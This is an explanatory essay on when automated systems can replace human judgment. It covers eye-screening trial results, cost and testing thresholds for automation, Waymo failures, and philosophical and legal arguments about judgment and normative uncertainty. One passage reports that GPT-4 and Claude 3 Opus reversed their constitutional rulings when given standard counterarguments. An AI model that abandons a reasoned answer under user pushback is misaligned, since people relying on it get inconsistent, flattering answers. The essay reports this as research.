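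The developers tested the software on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. Specialists at a separate reading centre supplied the correct answers, using more detailed images. Among patients with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, or 87 percent, and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, or 90 percent.

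A system that misses one case in eight can be acceptable here because the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should return within a year, although a similar failure rate would be unacceptable on an airliner. If misses in successive years were independent, the software would miss the disease in the same patient two years in a row only about 1.6 percent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because software that misses a subtle sign once may miss it again, although the signs usually become clearer as the disease gets worse.

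The FDA also authorised it for a narrow group, which excludes people who already have a diagnosis of diabetic eye disease or symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. A negative result covers only one disease, so it doesn't replace a full eye examination, in which a doctor might notice glaucoma or a tumour.

Eye doctors did not examine the trial's patients in their usual way, so the trial can't show whether the software is better than they are. But many people with diabetes never have the yearly examination. Suppose eye doctors detect 95 percent of cases, but only half of patients go to one. Doctors would find 47.5 percent of all cases, while software that tests everyone at their regular appointment would find 87 percent. The software helps only if the people it refers see a specialist, so a fair comparison would follow patients through to treatment.

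### Conditions for replacing people

The same calculation applies to these examples. If automation saves *B* on each case and a failure costs an extra *H*, automation saves money overall when failures occur in less than *B*/*H* of cases. By the rule of three, a cautious organisation needs about 3*H*/*B* trials without a failure before it can be confident that the failure rate is that low. If the bank saves $10 on each file and a failure costs $25,000, it needs 7,500 such trials. If a failure costs $10 million, it needs 3 million.

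The harm from a failure must therefore have a limit, and it helps if people can reverse it. If customers appeal in time for a bank to correct nine out of ten failures at almost no cost, the average cost of a failure falls to $2,500 and the bank needs only 750 clean trials. If a single failure could destroy the bank, it will never collect enough trials, so it should limit the size of the loans the formula can approve.

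The task and the system must also stay stable long enough to test. If the bank decides 1,000 files a month and changes the formula every month, no version will reach 7,500 trials. The bank can count results from earlier versions only as far as it has reason to think the changes didn't matter. The school-bus fault came from a change in how Waymo's software predicted other road users, which nobody would have expected to affect stopping for children.

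A clean record is useful evidence only if someone can see the outcomes. If the bank discovers only a share *d* of its failures, *n* trials with no discovered failures give an upper limit of 3/(*d*·*n*) on the failure rate. A bank that finds one failure in five would therefore need 37,500 apparently clean trials instead of 7,500. A city that counts crashes but not blocked ambulances has the same problem, and driving more miles won't solve it because the city still won't count the blocked ambulances.

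The system also needs to detect when a case is outside its tested conditions. Eye-screening software can reject a blurred photograph, and a bank can set its formula to stop at an income outside the range of past data. But a self-driving car may not recognise that it has entered a closed freeway lane. If a system can't detect a limit, its operator has to impose it from outside, as California did by keeping the cars off freeways.

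Testing can't cover everything, so monitoring has to continue after the system is in use. The bank could limit the damage from a fault that testing missed by starting with small loans in one district and expanding only while the results remain good. The bank should also check each new version separately and record near misses and delays, because serious failures may be too rare to reveal a problem early. IIHS doubts that the current federal reporting system could provide this kind of monitoring for a large expansion of driverless cars.

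Finally, there must be a fallback that works when many cases need it at once. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo and San Francisco officials agreed at a hearing that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. A bank whose formula breaks down can usually make applicants wait a week while it finds people to read their files, but an airliner can't wait, so the person or system that takes over must already be on board and ready when the failure happens.

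## Does judgment include something that accuracy cannot replace?

Suppose the bank has tested its formula on enough loans, can cheaply reverse most of the formula's mistakes, and loses less money using the formula than relying on its officers. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists would still object to replacing the officers. They might say that no set of rules can cover every case, that someone has to decide what matters before a prediction is useful, or that the bank owes the baker a decision by a person who can answer for it. People often treat these objections as one, but more testing could answer only some parts of them.

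### Can rules cover every case?

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws sometimes give the wrong result because they are general. He did not blame the law or the lawmaker, because he thought human affairs were too varied for any general statement to be right in every case. His remedy was equity, which means correcting the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said about the case. He compared equity to a lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

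Immanuel Kant described a different problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Suppose the bank tells its officers to ignore payments missed because of serious illness. An officer then has to decide whether the baker's illness was serious. The bank could define "serious" as a week in hospital, but someone would have to decide whether seven daytime visits count as a week. Every added rule must also be applied, so at some point the officer must apply a rule without another rule to explain how. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but not learn from instructions, and that a doctor or judge may know all the rules and still apply them badly.

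The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the uncertainty at the edges of legal rules "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. If they never thought about toy cars, they never decided whether a quiet park matters more than the children's fun, so a judge who rules on the toy car has to make that choice.

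Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond directly to a situation, much as Klein's fire commanders did. A program built from experts' stated rules would therefore perform more like a beginner than an expert.

### Systems that learn from examples

These arguments were strongest against programs that people wrote by hand. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes how AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had experts supply rules for computers to follow. By the 1980s it was clear that such programs could not cope with the complexity of many settings outside the laboratory or factory. Machine learning doesn't require anyone to state the rules. People recognise familiar faces without being able to explain how, and a computer can learn to recognise them from labelled photographs.

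Some of the philosophers' remedies even resemble how learned systems work. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, and developers train these systems on millions of examples. Aristotle's judge has to work out what a lawmaker would have said, and a language model can at least attempt that prediction. Kant's regress shows that someone or something must eventually apply a rule without consulting another rule, but it doesn't show that only a person can do this well.

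Dreyfus replied in the 1992 edition of his main book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that a system trained on examples might generalise from them differently from people unless it shared human needs and had a similar body. Researchers can test this by giving people and machines unusual cases. Some results support him. For example, language models changed their answers when researchers reworded an insurance question. But the best forecasting bots, which have neither bodies nor needs, now predict one-off events about as well as expert forecasters.

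No finite test can show that a system or a person will handle every possible case, and a system may not need to. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, illustrates this with an argument by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels because swerving will probably put them in a ditch. A driverless car with the same rule might respond badly to a kangaroo, while a good driver might cope. But if the car follows the squirrel rule better than people do, and kangaroos are rare, the car may still be the better choice.

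People may also have nothing to add in the hardest cases. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when nobody can predict the situation well enough to improve on a default action, a machine can take that action just as well as a person. The most complex tasks may therefore sometimes be easier to automate than simpler ones.

### Who decides what matters?

Better learning would not settle the case of Hart's toy car. A system could predict how most judges would rule, but if the judges themselves have to choose between quiet and children's fun, the system would only be predicting their choice.

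The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a related distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) between "deciding," which a computer can do by calculation, and "choosing," which requires human judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgment with reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel. For Smith, judgment requires a commitment to the world that the calculations are about, and to acting responsibly in it.

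Part of Smith's distinction is testable. Anyone who cared about the baker herself, and not only about her file, would want to know if a clerk had typed an extra zero in her income. We can test whether a system detects such mistakes, and designers can add checks to catch more of them. But a system could pass all these tests without caring about the baker, so we can't determine from its error rate whether it has judgment in Smith's full sense.

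Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" more narrowly. For them, prediction estimates which state the world is in, and judgment works out what each action would be worth in each state. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* in that state, the best action is the one with the highest total of:

*p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*), added up over all the states

Prediction supplies *p* and judgment supplies *u*. In one of their examples, a bank must approve or refuse a card purchase. The figures below are invented, and *c* is the harm from refusing an honest customer.

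| | Purchase is genuine | Purchase is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$4 | −$200 |
| Refuse | −*c* | $0 |

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 5 percent chance of fraud. Approving the purchase is then worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 200, or −$6.20 on average, and refusing it is worth −0.95*c*. If the bank sets *c* at $2, refusing costs $1.90 on average, so the bank should refuse. If it sets *c* at $20, refusing costs $19, so the bank should approve even though the prediction is the same.

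A more accurate model would make the exact value of *c* less important. If the bank knew for certain that a purchase was genuine, it would only need to know that approving it was better than refusing it. Accuracy can therefore replace some, but not all, of the work of setting payoffs.

Evidence can also help set *c*. The bank can measure how many customers close their accounts after a wrongful refusal and how much business it loses. It can't use those figures to decide how much to care about a customer who is humiliated at a restaurant but stays with the bank.

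### When a perfect prediction is worthless

In the model that Agrawal and colleagues propose, people don't know what an outcome is worth to them until they have thought about it, so even a perfect prediction can be useless on its own.

Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, each equally likely. Medication is worth 6 points to her, whichever illness she has. The side effects of surgery would depend on the illness. For each set of side effects, there is an even chance that she would hardly mind them, making surgery worth 10 points, or find them unbearable, making it worth 0. She won't know how she would feel about either set until she has thought about it.

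| What she knows | Average value of her best choice |
|---|---|
| Neither her illness nor how she feels about the side effects | 6 |
| Only her illness | 6 |
| Only how she feels about each set of side effects | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

If she learns only which illness she has, surgery is still worth 5 points on average, so she takes the medication, as she would have anyway. If she learns only how she feels about the side effects, she chooses surgery when she could accept both sets, which happens a quarter of the time, and averages 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. If she knows both, she chooses surgery half of the time and averages 8. A perfect diagnosis therefore adds nothing to her average if she hasn't thought about the side effects, and one point if she has. The full model also includes a penalty for the time spent thinking, which this example leaves out.

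Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2018 that an AI could not work out a person's payoffs for itself. That assumption looks weaker now that language models can predict people's judgments in some disputes. A model might one day predict how the patient would feel about surgery after a week's thought, and she could later say whether the prediction was right.

This is harder when people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. Cox gives the example of weekly screen-time reports, which show how people use their phones but not how they think they should use them. It is harder still when a decision affects many people. A survey of the bank's customers could predict what most of them think about excusing missed payments after an illness, but the majority's view might be unfair to the minority.

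### Moving the judgment elsewhere

People can set the payoffs long before a case arises. Agrawal and colleagues say driverless cars exist partly because people can describe fairly easily what a car should do in different situations. The designers then build their judgment into the software.

Law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden think the same happens when judges use AI to interpret a constitution. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), they call this the "law of conservation of judgment". Judges who want an objective answer still have to choose a model, a question and a method of interpretation, and the answer also depends on choices within the model that nobody sees.

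The Third Amendment to the US Constitution says that no soldier may be quartered in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. When two chatbots were asked whether this prevents a state governor from moving into someone's home, ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude said yes, because it took the amendment's purpose to be protecting homes from the government.

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus decide two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. Without instructions about method, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to use originalism, which interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, both overruled the precedents. Both also reversed their decisions when given standard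 counterarguments.

Newer models may be less likely to change an answer when a user argues against it. That would make them more consistent, but a judge would still have to decide whether to ask for an originalist reading.

Coan and Surden admit that their comparison with the conservation of energy is rough. Moving a judgment can change how good it is and how many people make it. If a bank's credit committee decides once how to treat missed payments after an illness, its decision replaces thousands of separate decisions by officers. The committee can spend a month on it, consult doctors and publish its reasons. But it will never meet the baker, and any mistake it makes will apply to everyone in her position.

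Researchers can give the same cases to several models, using several methods of interpretation, to see where the choice of model or method changes the result. But counting the answers won't show which method is right.

### Are some decisions for people only?

The computer scientist John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point, because there are jobs that computers shouldn't do even if they can.

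Cox reviews the reasons people give for a right to a human decision. People want an explanation they can challenge, and they may want to ask for mercy. They also want someone to notice facts that the system left out. Catherine Taylor, for example, could not get federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, and nobody corrected the error until one person took the trouble to look.

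According to Cox, the legal scholars Huq and Cary Coglianese reply that these reasons support only a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. An official can also treat an applicant as a number, and a hurried official may check a file less carefully than a computer would. If Taylor's complaint is that the background check was wrong, a more accurate one would resolve it. Researchers can settle much of this dispute by comparing error rates, waiting times and how often a human review catches a mistake.

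In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a machine can lack the right reasons for its rulings even if it never makes a mistake. The paper describes a "syntax monster" that uses only statistical patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain words tend to follow others. This explains how the monster produced the ruling, but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI that works by correlation has the same defect, and that a desirable legal system needs the right reasons as well as the right result.

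No accuracy test could refute this, because the monster's rulings are identical to the judge's. But its written ruling would contain the same legal reasons as the judge's, and Tom's lawyer could check them against the law and appeal if they were bad. The argument therefore depends on whether a ruling's stated reasons must also be what produced it. If they must, human judges sometimes fail to meet that requirement too. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character seems to have influenced judges who never mentioned it.

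### A judge who is unsure what to do

Cox argues that even an honest, careful judge will often fail to give the reasons that produced a decision. The argument starts from normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known.

In Cox's hypothetical case, an empty driverless car is heading for a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks the car and forces it to turn right, knowing that it will hit a cyclist, Primo. Primo sues her. The judge is equally confident in two legal theories. Under the first, Turner must pay because she used Primo as a mere means of saving others, while under the second, public necessity is a complete defence. Under each theory, the answer is obvious and the wrong answer is a serious mistake.

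Cox thinks the judge can rationally flip a coin when equally confident in the two theories. But the judge can't rationally admit this in the written opinion, because a coin toss is the wrong basis for deciding the case under either theory. The judge will therefore give the reasons of whichever theory the toss selected and leave out the toss. Cox thinks the same problem arises when a judge's confidence is less evenly divided.

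If Cox is right, requiring the true reasons behind a decision doesn't favour human judges in the hard cases where people most want an explanation. But the argument assumes that a rational judge may leave the uncertainty out. Someone who thinks judges should always disclose it could still require both people and machines to do so.

### When "better" is uncertain

Cox also uses normative uncertainty to argue against Huq and Coglianese. If people don't know what would make a decision better, they can't work out how to build the machine from a right to the better decision. Designers may be tempted to pick the normative theory they find most plausible and program the machine to follow it.

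Suppose the designers are 51 percent confident in a theory that allows a judge to rule for either side, and 49 percent confident in one that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. A ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, so it is the safe choice. But a machine that follows only the more plausible theory might rule for the defendant.

The harm from each mistake matters too. Suppose the bank is 90 percent confident that it should refuse the baker and that lending to her would be a minor mistake. It is 10 percent confident that penalising her for an illness would be a grave injustice. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the injustice as 100, approving the loan has an expected harm of 0.9 and refusing it has an expected harm of 10. Approving the loan is therefore the less harmful choice in expectation, but a formula based only on the view the bank considers most likely would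 refuse her.

A programmer could instead give the machine both views and let it do this calculation. Cox replies that different moral or legal theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, so the figures of 1 and 100 may have no basis. Human decision-makers have no general solution to this problem either. Cox's argument is therefore stronger against building a single theory into a machine than in favour of human decision-makers.

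Cox suggests that people can choose how much to settle at once more easily than automated systems can. Ordinary automated systems settle a large class of cases in advance, while a person can decide one case at a time. Driving suits advance decisions because nobody has time to deliberate during a crash. Courts may do better with narrower decisions, since part of their job is to deal with hard cases when people bring them.

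How much a group decides at once can change the result, even if nobody changes their mind. In a standard example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for breaking a contract.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

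If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each question separately, the majority finds that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, so the defendant must pay. Cox suggests that a single judge torn between three theories could face a similar problem. If the questions had known answers, knowing how accurately each judge answers each one would help a court choose between the procedures, but it would not help if the judges disagree about what the law ought to require.

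Deciding case by case also has a drawback that Cox's argument doesn't remove. Two officers unsure how much an illness should count may decide differently, so two identical bakers could get different answers. One compromise is a system designed to treat people's preferences as uncertain and ask about them. Cox describes early research on such systems and thinks they could suit even courts, as long as people stay involved. The bank's system could ask an officer about the baker's note and raise the question with the credit committee if similar notes kept appearing.

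None of this settles who should be responsible for the decision. The bank could make a named manager responsible for every decision made with the formula, without requiring the manager to read each file. Evidence can show whether this works, for example whether customers get mistakes corrected and whether managers face consequences for a bad formula. Green's review of oversight policies is a reason for doubt, since he found that they can shift blame to front-line workers with little control over the system.

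Some people would still think the baker deserves a hearing from a person, even if the person is no more accurate than the formula. Evidence can't show that they are wrong, but it can show how many more mistakes human decisions would lead to. If officers make 150 mistakes in every 10,000 applications and the formula makes 100, giving everyone a human decision means 50 more mistakes, some of which will be refusals of people who would have repaid.
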